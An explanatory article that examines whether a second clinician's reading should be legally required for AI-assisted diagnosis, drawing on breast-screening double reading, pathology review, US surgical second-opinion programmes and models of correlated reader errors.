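# Should a second human opinion be mandatory for AI-assisted medical diagnosis?

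## What would a mandatory second opinion on an AI-assisted diagnosis require?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to many medical diagnoses. Software may mark a suspicious area on a scan, rank cases by risk or propose a diagnosis from a patient's records. A diagnosis is AI-assisted if a clinician still makes the final decision, and autonomous if the system issues a result without a clinician reading the case. Whenever AI contributed to a diagnosis, a second-reading rule would legally require a second clinician to assess the case independently before the patient hears the result or starts treatment.

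The proposal borrows from two older practices, the second opinion and double reading. In a second opinion, someone who took no part in the first assessment independently assesses a diagnosis or treatment plan. In double reading, two readers interpret the same image or slide. Most of the good evidence on second readers comes from breast screening, so this section starts by following a single mammogram (an X-ray of the breast).

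### One mammogram, from image to letter

A woman of 55 with no symptoms has a mammogram at a routine screening appointment in England. *Breast screening* (2024), the government's guidance for English screening services, requires two readers to interpret every mammogram. Each reader records in a national computer system whether she should return to routine screening or be recalled for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small panel. She should have her result within two weeks of the appointment. The letter either gives the all-clear or invites her to an assessment clinic, where doctors find out whether she has cancer. Almost all of this double reading ends in an all-clear, because fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to a University of Cambridge statement reported by Zhang (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

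AI can enter the sequence in four roles. In the most limited one, it marks findings for the reader by showing heat maps or scores on the screen during the ordinary reading, and its output doesn't count as a separate opinion. Of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), two used AI this way.

AI can also score cases by risk, and clinics can use the score to decide how many people read each one. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in the same review, used a scale from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists. All the others went to one, who saw the software's marks only for scores of 8 and 9. Other designs in the review skip the human reader for the lowest scores.

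When AI acts as one of two readers, a single radiologist and the software each assess the images. Most of the designs that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed involve a second radiologist only if the two assessments conflict. Another version has no second radiologist and recalls the woman if either the radiologist or the software flags her.

Finally, AI can report alone. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had European certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). A Spanish trial of about 31,000 women compared a similar workflow with ordinary double reading. The software scored roughly 70% of examinations as low risk, and the workflow counted these as normal without a radiologist (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

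The woman in the example might encounter two of these roles in EDITH, a British trial that began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and plans to include 660,000 women. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. The researchers assign whole clinic days to these groups at random. In the first, two experts read the mammogram as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores the images before anyone reads them. One expert reads those with a low score, two read those with a high score, and a very high score sends the case to arbitration whatever the readers think. If the software cannot process a mammogram, for instance because of breast implants, two people read it. The woman never learns which group she was in and, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant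 Information Sheet* (2026), gets her result "in the usual way".

The sheet also promises that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. In practice, a second person seems more likely to check a recall than an all-clear. If an expert wants to recall a woman with a low AI score, the case goes to arbitration and a second person joins. If the expert agrees with the low score, they close the case alone, which a second-reading rule would forbid.

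### How to measure what a second reader adds

The table shows invented but realistic counts for 10,000 women at one round of screening.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 9,680 out of 9,920, or 97.6%. The recall rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%, and four in five of the recalled women do not have cancer.

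Nobody knows the number 20 on the day of the screen. It emerges later, partly through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screen that found nothing. Perhaps 12 of the 20 women notice a lump before their next invitation, and the next screen finds the other eight cancers. Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, since some tumours become visible only after the screen, but they are the best check on an all-clear. Data on them are slow to collect, and EDITH's main analysis will compare detection and recall before they are available. According to ISRCTN, the final analysis requires a second screening round for every woman or more than three years of follow-up.

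Suppose now that a second reader can recall anyone the first reader cleared, and finds 6 more cancers but also recalls 100 more healthy women. Sensitivity rises to 82.5% and specificity falls to 96.6%. An arbitrator can cancel some of the needless recalls but can do little about the 14 cancers still missed, because cases that both readers cleared do not normally go to arbitration.

EDITH's researchers had to make a value judgement in advance about how many extra recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer. They treat one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. For recalls they test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old by more than a preset margin, in this case two extra recalls per 1,000. Both the counts and the acceptable trade-off would be quite different in a clinic where most patients are already ill.

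### Five rules that share a name

People who want "a human in the loop" or "a second opinion" on AI may have any of five rules in mind.

Human review is the least demanding requirement. One clinician checks the AI's output before anyone uses it, and no additional person is needed. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends something close to this. In its practice recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*), AI is an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

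The second-reading rule would require a second clinician to review every AI-assisted diagnosis, even if the first has no doubts and the patient hasn't asked for a review. Its effect would depend on current practice. In English breast screening, it would make the existing practice of double reading a legal requirement and prevent either of EDITH's AI pathways from becoming routine, since both leave some women with one human reader. In the United States, where single reading is the norm according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), it would add a reader to each AI-assisted mammogram. It could also add a reader in some British clinics. Guidance there does not require double reading for women who come to a clinic with symptoms, as RAD Magazine's *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* notes, and departments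 differ in what they do.

A narrower rule would send only selected cases to a second clinician. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a retrospective study of 306,839 mammograms, covers two ways to select them. In one, the software's result counts as the second reading whenever it matches the first reader's, and a second person reads only the cases where they disagree. In the other, the software's result counts only when both results are "no recall", so a second person reads every case that either the software or the first reader would recall.

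Another approach is to let patients decide. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that patients should be able to ask for an independent opinion and that health services should have to provide one. This right costs less than a mandatory second opinion because most patients will not use it, but for the same reason it gives weaker protection against missed disease. Ploug and Holm observe that patients typically seek second opinions when much is at stake and they have some reason for doubt. A woman who receives an all-clear letter has no reason to think that much is at stake or to doubt the result, and a patient who does not know that AI was used has nothing to prompt them to ask.

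The fifth rule would let a second, independent AI system give the second opinion, which Ploug and Holm think could be enough. No second clinician would be involved.

### What a drafter must settle

The rule would first have to define when a second opinion is required, and "AI contributed to the diagnosis" is a vague criterion. In MASAI, a radiologist who read a mammogram with a score of 5 saw no marks from the software, yet the software was the reason nobody else read it. A sensible definition would cover that case and also address autonomous AI. A rule limited to AI-assisted diagnosis would require two clinicians when software helps a doctor but none when software works alone, which would give hospitals an incentive to remove the doctor.

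A mandate would also have to define who counts as a second reader. England does this precisely for breast screening. Under *Breast screening*, a reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year, 4,000 of them from screening, and must be the first reader for 1,500. Two radiographers with advanced training may read the same case, so neither reader needs a medical degree, although a lone arbitrator must be at consultant level. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2025) allows one service to read for another, so the readers can work in different buildings. Few other diagnoses have a comparable threshold for readers. A tired junior colleague from the same ward would satisfy a statute that required only "a second clinician", but a specialist in the disease might not be within reach if the statute required one.

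The word "independently" also needs a definition. In blinded reading, the second reader does not see the first reader's conclusion. The English screening software offers this, but services do not have to use it, and *Breast screening* warns that the accompanying paperwork can reveal the first opinion. With AI, two clinicians may also agree because they both started from the software's score, which readers in EDITH's sorting group know. A drafter could require that the colleague's opinion, the AI's output or both be hidden from the second clinician. The の rule could instead require the second clinician to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output, which keeps the AI's help available but takes longer.

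Two clinicians will sometimes disagree, and a third will sometimes be needed to settle the diagnosis. Screening services have arbitrators for this purpose. A general hospital would have to find a third clinician, hold a case meeting or let the treating doctor decide. Letting the treating doctor decide requires no extra clinician or meeting, but it makes the second opinion only advisory. Whoever drafts the rule must also specify whether the AI's output can settle a disagreement.

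Ploug and Holm list the patient, the insurer and the public payer as possible funders of the second opinion. Many health systems fund second opinions only in defined situations, and some require payers to offer them for particular procedures. Those arrangements suit second opinions that patients can decline. If second opinions were mandatory, charging patients would add a fee to every AI-assisted diagnosis. Charging hospitals would give managers a reason to switch the software off, or to be vague about when staff had used it.

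Emergencies are the hardest cases for a mandate to cover. Ploug and Holm point out that second opinions currently work only for non-urgent care, because the second physician needs time. They also expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, to be more likely under time pressure. An exemption for emergencies would therefore remove the requirement where doctors may be most likely to rely on the software. Without an exemption, a patient with a suspected stroke could lose brain tissue while the hospital looks for a second reader. The rule might let the first clinician act at once and require the second reading within hours. That would work for a fracture missed on an X-ray, but the second reading would come too late to prevent an operation that had already been performed.

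### When there is no image to read again

The second reader of a mammogram sees the same image as the first, and a researcher can show it to more people years later. The same is true of tissue slides and heart tracings.

A second doctor cannot fully check a diagnosis reached in conversation by reading the notes. The diagnosis rests on what the patient said, which depends on what the first doctor asked, and the notes record only part of it. If they do not mention weight loss, the second doctor cannot tell whether the patient's weight was steady or the first doctor never asked. An AI summary of a long medical record poses a similar problem, but the second doctor can go back to the original record if there is time.

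As Ploug and Holm describe second opinions, the second physician studies the notes and may also examine the patient or order new tests. The work can therefore range from a ten-minute file review to a complete second consultation. If a law said only "assess the case", hospitals could choose the file review, and the second physician would not see anything the first doctor left out of the notes. A new consultation avoids this problem but can introduce evidence the first doctor never had, because a rash may have spread or a pain moved by then. The two doctors may therefore disagree even if the first made no mistake.

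For this reason, results from double reading apply best to other scans and to slides, though even there the share of patients with the disease and the readers' skill will differ. The results apply poorly to diagnoses made in conversation, because the second clinician is partly collecting new evidence.

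## Where do health systems already use second opinions and second readings?

Many health systems already pay for a second clinician to check certain diagnoses. In European breast screening, a second reader checks either every mammogram or every one the first reader judged normal. Pathology laboratories select difficult cases for a second review. Patients can ask for a second opinion before major surgery, and in the 1970s and 1980s many American insurers made one compulsory for certain operations. The table compares the main arrangements.

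| Setting | What triggers the second assessment | Does the second clinician know the first conclusion? | Who pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, England | Every screening mammogram | Often; each service chooses | National Health Service (NHS) | Programme standard |
| Breast screening, Germany | Every screening mammogram | No | Statutory health insurance | National directive |
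| Breast screening, France | A first reading of "normal" | Yes | Statutory health insurance | Ministerial order |
| Mammography, United States | Usually nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Custom |
| Cytology, Dutch laboratory group | A difficult, suspicious or inconsistent case | No | Laboratory | Laboratory policy |
| Cervical smears, United States | Selection from the negative smears | Yes | Laboratory | Federal regulation |
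| Planned operations, Germany | The patient's request | Usually | Statutory health insurance | Statute |
| Elective surgery, United States, 1970s and 1980s | A recommendation to operate | Yes | Insurer | Insurance terms or state rules |

### Screening mammography

Double reading in England is based on the breast screening programme's own standards, and no statute requires it. Centres differ in how independently the second reader works. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for only 34% of the women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed about 75% of the time if the decision was visible and 70% if it was hidden. The centres also differed in other ways, which may explain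 part of the gap. If seeing the first decision sways the second reader, this matters because a woman whom both readers recall often skips arbitration. Some centres arbitrate even those cases, to keep their recall rates down.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers and an arbiter as the European standard for such screening. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend double reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty. They also advise programmes to keep the second reader when AI supports the first, though they rate the evidence for this as very low certainty.

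Sweden follows this standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* reports that the MASAI trial compared AI-supported screening with double reading, which was the usual care. In Germany, two doctors read each screening mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses any case that either finds suspicious. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a Dutch practice in which two radiologists who disagree discuss the case, and the woman goes for further tests if either still thinks it necessary. This favours recall, whereas in England an arbitrator could overrule the radiologist who wants further tests.

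France's breast screening programme uses a second reader only to check mammograms that the first reader judged normal. The radiologist who takes the mammogram also examines the woman, and if anything looks suspicious, further tests start at once without a second reading. If nothing does, she goes home with a provisional report and a regional centre arranges for another radiologist to reread the images. A ministerial order, summarised in AP-HP's *Arrêté du 16 novembre 2016 relatif à la mammographie numérique* (2016), provides for these two stages. According to the Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage des cancers du sein* (2025), the second reading finds about 6% of the cancers that the programme detects. It also raises the share of women with a positive reading from 6% to 7% and delays the final result by about two weeks.

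In France, the second reader always knows that the first radiologist found nothing. If the second reader sees something, the images go back to the first radiologist, who decides on follow-up tests. Like France, Luxembourg lets women have their mammograms at scattered sites, but its health authority, the Direction de la santé, requires a central, blinded second reading, and a third expert or consensus reading if the two radiologists disagree. France could therefore have blinded its second readers without giving up local radiologists.

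In the United States, it is still standard practice for only one radiologist to read each mammogram. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, Solveig Hofvind, the head of Norway's screening programme, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee argue that more readers would probably benefit American patients.

The countries probably diverged more because they organise screening differently than because they disagree about accuracy. Most American women have mammograms as part of ordinary medical care, and no central body is responsible for finding a second reader. Within France, too, the about 11% of eligible women who arrange screening outside the national programme get no second reading, as a radiologist points out in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Cancer du sein le dépistage organisé doit évoluer*.

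Double reading also depends on having enough trained staff. Britain trained radiographers, who take the mammograms, to read them as well. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) credits this with giving the NHS the capacity for double reading. Of the 360 readers in a large English trial summarised by NIHR Evidence, 143 were radiographers and 186 were radiologists. A country that allowed only doctors to read mammograms would need many more doctors to do so.

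Mammograms are also unusually easy to read twice, since they arrive in batches and the question is always whether to recall the woman. But French second readers still view the images on light boxes, so the programme would have to go digital before it could use AI. Mathelin (2026) reports that France's national auditors want the authorities to plan for and regulate that use.

### Pathology and cytology

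Pathologists more often choose which cases get a second reading. *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading* (Kuijpers, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes a Dutch group of three laboratories that set up a team of two specialists in cytology, the study of loose cells under a microscope. General pathologists at two of the sites sent the team cases they found difficult or suspicious, and cases in which the diagnosis conflicted with a colleague's view, the patient's symptoms or the results of special stains. The specialists did not see the first diagnosis.

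Over two years, the specialists reviewed 218 specimens that already had a recorded diagnosis. In 12.8% of them, they had a major disagreement with the first diagnosis, for example concluding that a specimen was benign instead of suspicious. Later tissue samples settled 22 of the disputed cases, major and minor, and supported the specialists in 21. The reviewed cases had already raised some doubt, so the figures overstate how often a second reading would change an ordinary diagnosis.

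Kuijpers and colleagues also looked for errors among cases that nobody had sent for review. They took 100 specimens whose diagnosis a later tissue sample had contradicted, and had specialists reread them without seeing the original diagnosis. The specialists changed 43 diagnoses in agreement with the tissue, 17 of them from benign to malignant or the reverse. The first pathologists had probably felt sure of these cases, and a rule that required a second opinion only when the first clinician had doubts would miss such errors. The researchers nevertheless judged that double reading of every specimen would cost too much.

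American laboratories must recheck some cervical smears, however confident the first examiner was. Under regulations for the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a pathologist or a qualified senior colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that a cytotechnologist, a technician trained to screen cells, has judged negative. The laboratory chooses some of these at random and includes others from women at higher risk of cervical cancer, and it must wait for the second examination before reporting their results.

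This legal rule closely resembles the proposal for AI, since it requires a second human reading before the patient hears the result. But it works mainly as quality control, because rereading one smear in ten can expose a careless examiner while missing most individual mistakes.

### Second opinions at the patient's request

In Germany, patients decide whether they want a second opinion before a planned operation. Section 27b of Social Code Book V gives people with statutory insurance a right to one for operations on an official list, which focuses on procedures that surgeons may recommend too often. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell the patient about this right, normally at least ten days before the operation. The doctor who will perform the operation cannot give the second opinion. The directive that put this right into practice dates from December 2018, according to *Does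 the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?*. Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* that German law also sets quality criteria that a second opinion must meet before insurers reimburse it.

Germans can also get second opinions less formally, by visiting another doctor, usually at their insurer's expense, or by using one of the insurers' own programmes. In a survey cited by *Analysis of second opinion programs*, 24% of respondents had obtained at least one second opinion.

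Basic insurance in Canada, France and Israel doesn't cover second opinions before surgery, according to *Utilization of second medical opinions as a function of the payment method*. In the United States, several states passed laws in the 1990s to protect a patient's right to a second opinion. *Seeking a second medical opinion* notes that some insurance plans there still require a referral and a doctor from the plan's network.

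All these arrangements depend on the patient taking the initiative. *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* cites surveys in which 16% to 42% of patients sought second opinions. Far fewer used the voluntary programmes that American insurers offered before surgery, which is one reason some insurers made second opinions compulsory.

### Compulsory second opinions before surgery in the United States

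The closest precedent for a second-reading rule began in New York in 1972, when Eugene McCarthy, a doctor at Cornell University and New York Hospital, set up a second-opinion programme with a union benefit fund. In 1974 he reported that the second doctors had not confirmed 18.7% of recommended operations and that the programme had saved $2.63 for every dollar spent. This history comes from *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

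McCarthy's results interested Congress, which wanted to control the costs of Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In 1976 Massachusetts and Michigan made second opinions compulsory in their Medicaid programmes. At a hearing published as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), McCarthy estimated that 15 to 20 million Americans had a compulsory second-opinion programme in their health benefits.

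The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* describes the 14 state programmes that existed in 1990. Typically, when a surgeon recommended a non-emergency operation on the programme's list, the patient had to see another doctor, who judged whether it was necessary. Washington's list had two operations, Colorado's and Indiana's each had 27, and Oregon covered all elective inpatient surgery. Hysterectomy and tonsil removal were listed most often. If the patient skipped the second opinion, ten states paid nothing towards the operation, and the other four paid only part of the usual amount or only some of the bills.

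Five states paid for the operation only if the second doctor agreed. The other nine paid even if the second doctor disagreed, so the final decision remained with the patient.

Most states tried to make the second doctor independent. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors, and seven barred the second doctor from performing the operation. Missouri and Tennessee had neither restriction. At the 1985 hearing, Larry Penberthy, an engineer, warned senators that a second doctor could be the first one's business partner or could follow the same surgical fad. He had sought six more opinions after a cardiologist urged him to have bypass surgery within ten days.

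#### How often the doctors disagreed

McCarthy told the senators that second doctors in compulsory programmes did not confirm 14% to 18% of operations. Between two-thirds and almost 80% of these patients did not have the operation during follow-up of up to five years. Second doctors disagreed less often in the state programmes. Among the eight that supplied recent figures, the rate averaged 4.9% and ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan. In Michigan, Massachusetts and Washington, about half of the patients whose second doctor disagreed had the surgery anyway.

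Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota reported the lowest rates of disagreement, and all three refused to pay for an operation that the second doctor had not confirmed. Second doctors there may have hesitated to disagree when doing so would block a colleague's operation, or surgeons in those states may have proposed fewer doubtful operations. Oregon's rate may also be low because its programme covered so many routine procedures. The figures don't show which of these explanations hold, or which doctor was right when two disagreed, so they don't measure how often doctors made mistakes.

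#### What the programmes saved

The consulting firm Abt Associates evaluated the Massachusetts programme for the federal government in the early 1980s and found that it had cut operations by 20% and saved an estimated $1 million a year. Disagreement between doctors alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. In Michigan, second doctors did not confirm the need for about one operation in ten, and half of those went ahead anyway, so disagreement prevented only about 5% of the operations reviewed.

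The evaluators explained this as a "sentinel effect", in which surgeons recommended fewer operations because they knew another doctor would review their decisions. Voluntary programmes had no such effect. According to McCarthy, only 1% to 3% of eligible patients used them.

The evidence for the savings was weaker than the early reports suggested. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) found shortcomings in every study they reviewed, such as no proper control group, incomplete costs or too short a follow-up. Without a control group, a fall in surgery could also reflect changes in medical practice that would have happened anyway. They concluded that the value of the programmes remained an open question. More recent insurer programmes for spinal surgery have had conflicting results. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites one after which surgery rates fell by 29% and another during which they rose by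 9%.

#### Why most programmes ended

In 1983 the inspector general recommended compulsory second opinions for all of Medicare and Medicaid and predicted savings of $157 million a year. The agency that ran both refused because there was little experience with compulsory programmes. In 1986 it proposed that state Medicaid programmes require a second opinion for at least ten common operations, unless a programme had an equally effective review system. In 1990 it tentatively decided to drop the proposal. By then the inspector general agreed, because few states had evaluated their programmes and the results were inconsistent.

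The financial case for these programmes weakened over time. Wisconsin's programme saved money in 1981 and broke even in 1985. When evaluators looked again around 1990, they examined two operations and found a favourable ratio of savings to costs for only one. Private insurers told the inspector general that the early savings were no longer possible because second doctors by then usually agreed with the recommendation to operate. Michigan closed its programme in 1990, partly because so many patients went ahead with surgery against the second doctor's advice. Officials there also thought surgeons had become used to peer review and changed their habits.

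The available studies could not show whether second-opinion programmes had made surgeons more careful or practice had changed for other reasons. If the programmes were responsible, the low rate of disagreement was a sign of success, and closing them could bring the old habits back. Otherwise, the second consultations had become an unnecessary expense.

Insurers also had a cheaper alternative called prior review, in which a reviewer working for the insurer checks a proposed treatment before the insurer agrees to pay. A 1983 survey found that 14% of corporate health plans required prior approval for non-emergency hospital admissions. A 1988 survey found such programmes at 95 of 100 large firms, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Controlling Costs and Changing Patient Care?* (1989). Reviewers increasingly sent patients for a second opinion only if the reason for treatment seemed doubtful.

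A few surgical second-opinion programmes survived. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997), which McCarthy co-wrote, evaluated one for a New York union. Second doctors did not confirm the need for 490 of 5,601 proposed operations (9%), and 62% of those patients had no operation in the next two years. The programme returned $1.34 for every dollar spent, about half of what McCarthy had reported in 1974.

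### From surgery to AI-assisted diagnosis

The difference in use between voluntary and compulsory programmes would probably also appear with AI-assisted diagnosis. Even patients with doubts may worry about offending their doctor. McCarthy said at least half of patients in second-opinion programmes asked the organisers not to tell their own physician. If the law required a second opinion, patients would not have to ask for one.

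The sentinel effect might also apply to AI-assisted diagnosis. A doctor who expects a colleague to check the case may examine the AI's output more carefully. The surgical programmes are weak evidence for this, because they showed only that surgeons recommended fewer operations. In diagnosis, the first reader might instead take less care and count on the second to find any mistakes.

A rule for AI would also need independence requirements like those in the state programmes, extended to cover two doctors who rely on the same software. Legislators would have to keep the rule up to date. Most states rarely revised their lists of operations, and some had not changed them since the early 1980s. Colorado reviewed its list every year to account for new technology and changes in practice, an approach that would suit fast-changing software better.

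The financial results of the surgical programmes do not apply to AI-assisted diagnosis. Those programmes reviewed only recommendations to operate, so a second doctor could prevent an unnecessary operation but never saw a patient whose first doctor had wrongly advised against surgery. They saved money because operations were cancelled and patients missed less work. A second reader of AI-assisted diagnoses would also check all-clear results, as happens in French screening. Each disease found this way leads to more tests and treatment, which may greatly benefit the patient but will often cost the insurer more in the short run.

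The surgical programmes covered only operations that could wait, not emergencies, but distance could still be a problem. When the committee's chairman asked Wallace Law, a patient who had avoided back surgery, whether the law should require second opinions, Law said it depended on where people lived and what medical facilities they had. He thought a waiver for those who could not easily reach a second doctor might solve this. An AI rule might need similar waivers for rural hospitals, unless a specialist elsewhere could review the case remotely.

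## Why does a second reading catch some errors and miss others?

Double reading, laboratory review and second opinions before surgery all depend on the second clinician getting right what the first got wrong. How often that happens depends partly on skill and partly on whether the two clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same patients. Even a highly skilled second reader adds little if they tend to miss the same things as the first.

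### Two readers and a hundred patients

Suppose that each of two readers misses a share *m* of the patients who have a disease. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same patient is *m* × *m*. In practice errors are usually related, and a correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same patients. The chance that both miss a patient is then

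*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. At *r* = 1 the total is *m*, so the second reader catches none of the errors that the first missed.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and two readers each miss 20% of them. If the readers' errors are unrelated, the second reader catches 16 of the 20 patients the first one misses, and both miss only 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reader is just as skilled but catches only 8 of the 20, and both miss 12.

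Blinded reading stops one reader from influencing another, but their errors can still be correlated because some cases are harder than others. If two-thirds of tumours are so plain that nobody misses them, and each reader misses 60% of the remaining third, then each reader misses 20 tumours in 100. Two readers working independently both miss 36% of the harder third, or 12 tumours, as with the correlation of 0.5 above. A third reader would still leave about 7 undetected.

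The miss rate in the formula counts only people who have the disease, but some published error rates cover all patients. On chest X-rays of patients with confirmed disease, radiologists miss about a third of significant abnormalities, according to research cited by Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond the First Read*. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement rates of only 1–3% among radiologists in studies with an everyday mix of normal and abnormal cases. Both figures can be right, since most ordinary X-rays leave little to disagree about. A hospital that rechecked a random sample of its reports would probably find a rate near the lower figure, and might wrongly conclude that its radiologists rarely miss disease.

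### How the rule for combining readings changes the errors

The same formula applies to false alarms, with the false-alarm rate in place of *m*. The effect on patients depends on what happens when the readers disagree. The table gives an invented example in which each reader misses 20% of the 100 people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10% of the 1,000 who don't. Under arbitration, a third reader settles the disagreements and gets a quarter of them wrong.

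| Rule | Missed, unrelated errors | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, unrelated errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall if either reader says so | 4 | 12 | 190 | 145 |
| Recall only if both say so | 36 | 28 | 10 | 55 |
| Arbitration | 12 | 16 | 55 | 78 |

If either reader can call a patient back for more tests, the pair misses only the people whom both overlook, but it also produces the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but misses anyone whom either reader overlooks. The more correlated the readers' errors are, the closer each rule comes to the results of a single reader, which reduces both its benefits and its harms.

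Arbitration is the only rule in the table that reduces both kinds of error, and only because the arbitrator is right more often than not. An arbitrator who decided by tossing a coin would bring the totals back to 20 missed patients and 100 false alarms, and the process would take three people's time. Disputed cases tend to be difficult, so a service can't assume that its arbitrators will do as well on them as on ordinary cases.

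The choice between the rules also depends on how common the disease is. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares ways of combining a clinician's judgement with an AI system's. According to the paper, requiring both to agree on a positive result may beat the clinician alone when the disease is rare, because it removes false alarms. Acting on either positive result may beat the AI alone when the disease is common. The paper measures performance by the share of correct decisions, which counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. That is a poor measure for breast screening, where cancer is so rare that a programme that never recalled anyone would be more than 99% accurate.

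### What changed when English readers could not see the first decision

Difficult cases can lead two readers to make the same errors, and if the second reader can see the first decision, its influence makes their errors more correlated. The best evidence on this is Cooper and colleagues' study of 1.1 million English women, part of a trial of reading order called CO-OPS, but the study did not randomise whether second readers could see the first decision.

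Second readers were about five percentage points more likely to agree with the first reader's decision to recall a woman if they could see it. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made no measurable difference. In the researchers' model for a woman's first screen, second readers recalled 2.32% of cleared women when they could see the decision and 2.33% when they could not. Perhaps an all-clear has little influence because readers expect one for almost every mammogram, whereas a recall gives them a reason to look for an abnormality.

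When second readers were blinded, services recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration, against 4.16% without blinding, or about two fewer per 1,000. Of the recalled women, 22.1% had cancer, against 20.6% without blinding. Specificity was a little higher with blinding (96.89% against 96.68%), and sensitivity was almost the same (82.4% against 82.6%). Cooper and colleagues think that unblinded second readers copied some of the first readers' needless recalls, which then bypassed arbitration.

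Blinding may not explain the whole difference. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though first readers had no earlier decision to see in either case. They may have read differently when they expected a colleague to see their opinion, or the centres that used blinding may have had better readers. Six centres used both methods, and their results were similar to the overall results, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

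A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, found that blinding second readers had a much larger effect on missed cancers. With blinding, sensitivity rose from 75.5% to 83.1%, interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens, and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Every disagreement in the Dutch study led to a recall, which could find a cancer or alarm a healthy woman. In England, the extra disagreements went to arbitrators, who could cancel the false alarms. The difference in false alarms between the two countries fits the table above. The difference in missed cancers is harder to explain, because English second readers didn't seem to defer to all-clears even without blinding.

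The English counts also allow a rough estimate of *r* for blinded readers, whose errors were far from independent even though they could not see each other's decisions. In the blinded group, 4,123 women had a cancer that either screening found or doctors diagnosed within the next three years. Screening found 3,355 of these, of which the first reader had flagged 3,066 and the second 3,226. If their misses had been unrelated, both readers would have missed about 230 cancers. Screening missed 768, which would put the correlation at around 0.7. That is probably too high, because some of the tumours will have grown after the screen and arbitrators may have dismissed others that one reader had flagged. False alarms also overlapped heavily. Both readers recalled about 9,000 of the same women in whom screening found no cancer, compared with about 640 if their errors had been unrelated.

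These readers worked quickly through large batches of images, almost all of them normal. A doctor who gives a second opinion on a hospital patient usually knows the first diagnosis and often knows the colleague who made it. Conformity could easily be stronger in hospitals, particularly if the colleague is senior, but the screening figures don't measure how much stronger.

### Two clinicians who look at the same AI output

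The same AI output can lead two clinicians to make the same mistake, even if neither knows what the other decided. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked, both may be reassured and miss it. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study in which a reassuring AI output led readers to search images containing cancer less thoroughly.

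Diagnostic software can help each clinician miss fewer tumours yet cause a pair to miss more, because both are likely to miss the tumours it leaves unmarked. In an invented example, the software marks 90 of 100 patients who have a tumour. A clinician working without it misses 20 tumours. A clinician who sees its output misses 10% of the marked tumours and 70% of the unmarked ones, or 16 in total (9 + 7). Assume that two clinicians read each case, their errors are otherwise independent, and a patient goes for further tests if either reading is positive. On average, a pair working without the software then misses 4 tumours, while a pair that sees its output misses 5.8.

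| The two readings | Patients missed by both |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians without AI | 4.0 |
| Two clinicians who saw the same AI output | 5.8 |
| One clinician who saw it and one who did not | 3.2 |
| The AI alone and one clinician without it | 2.0 |

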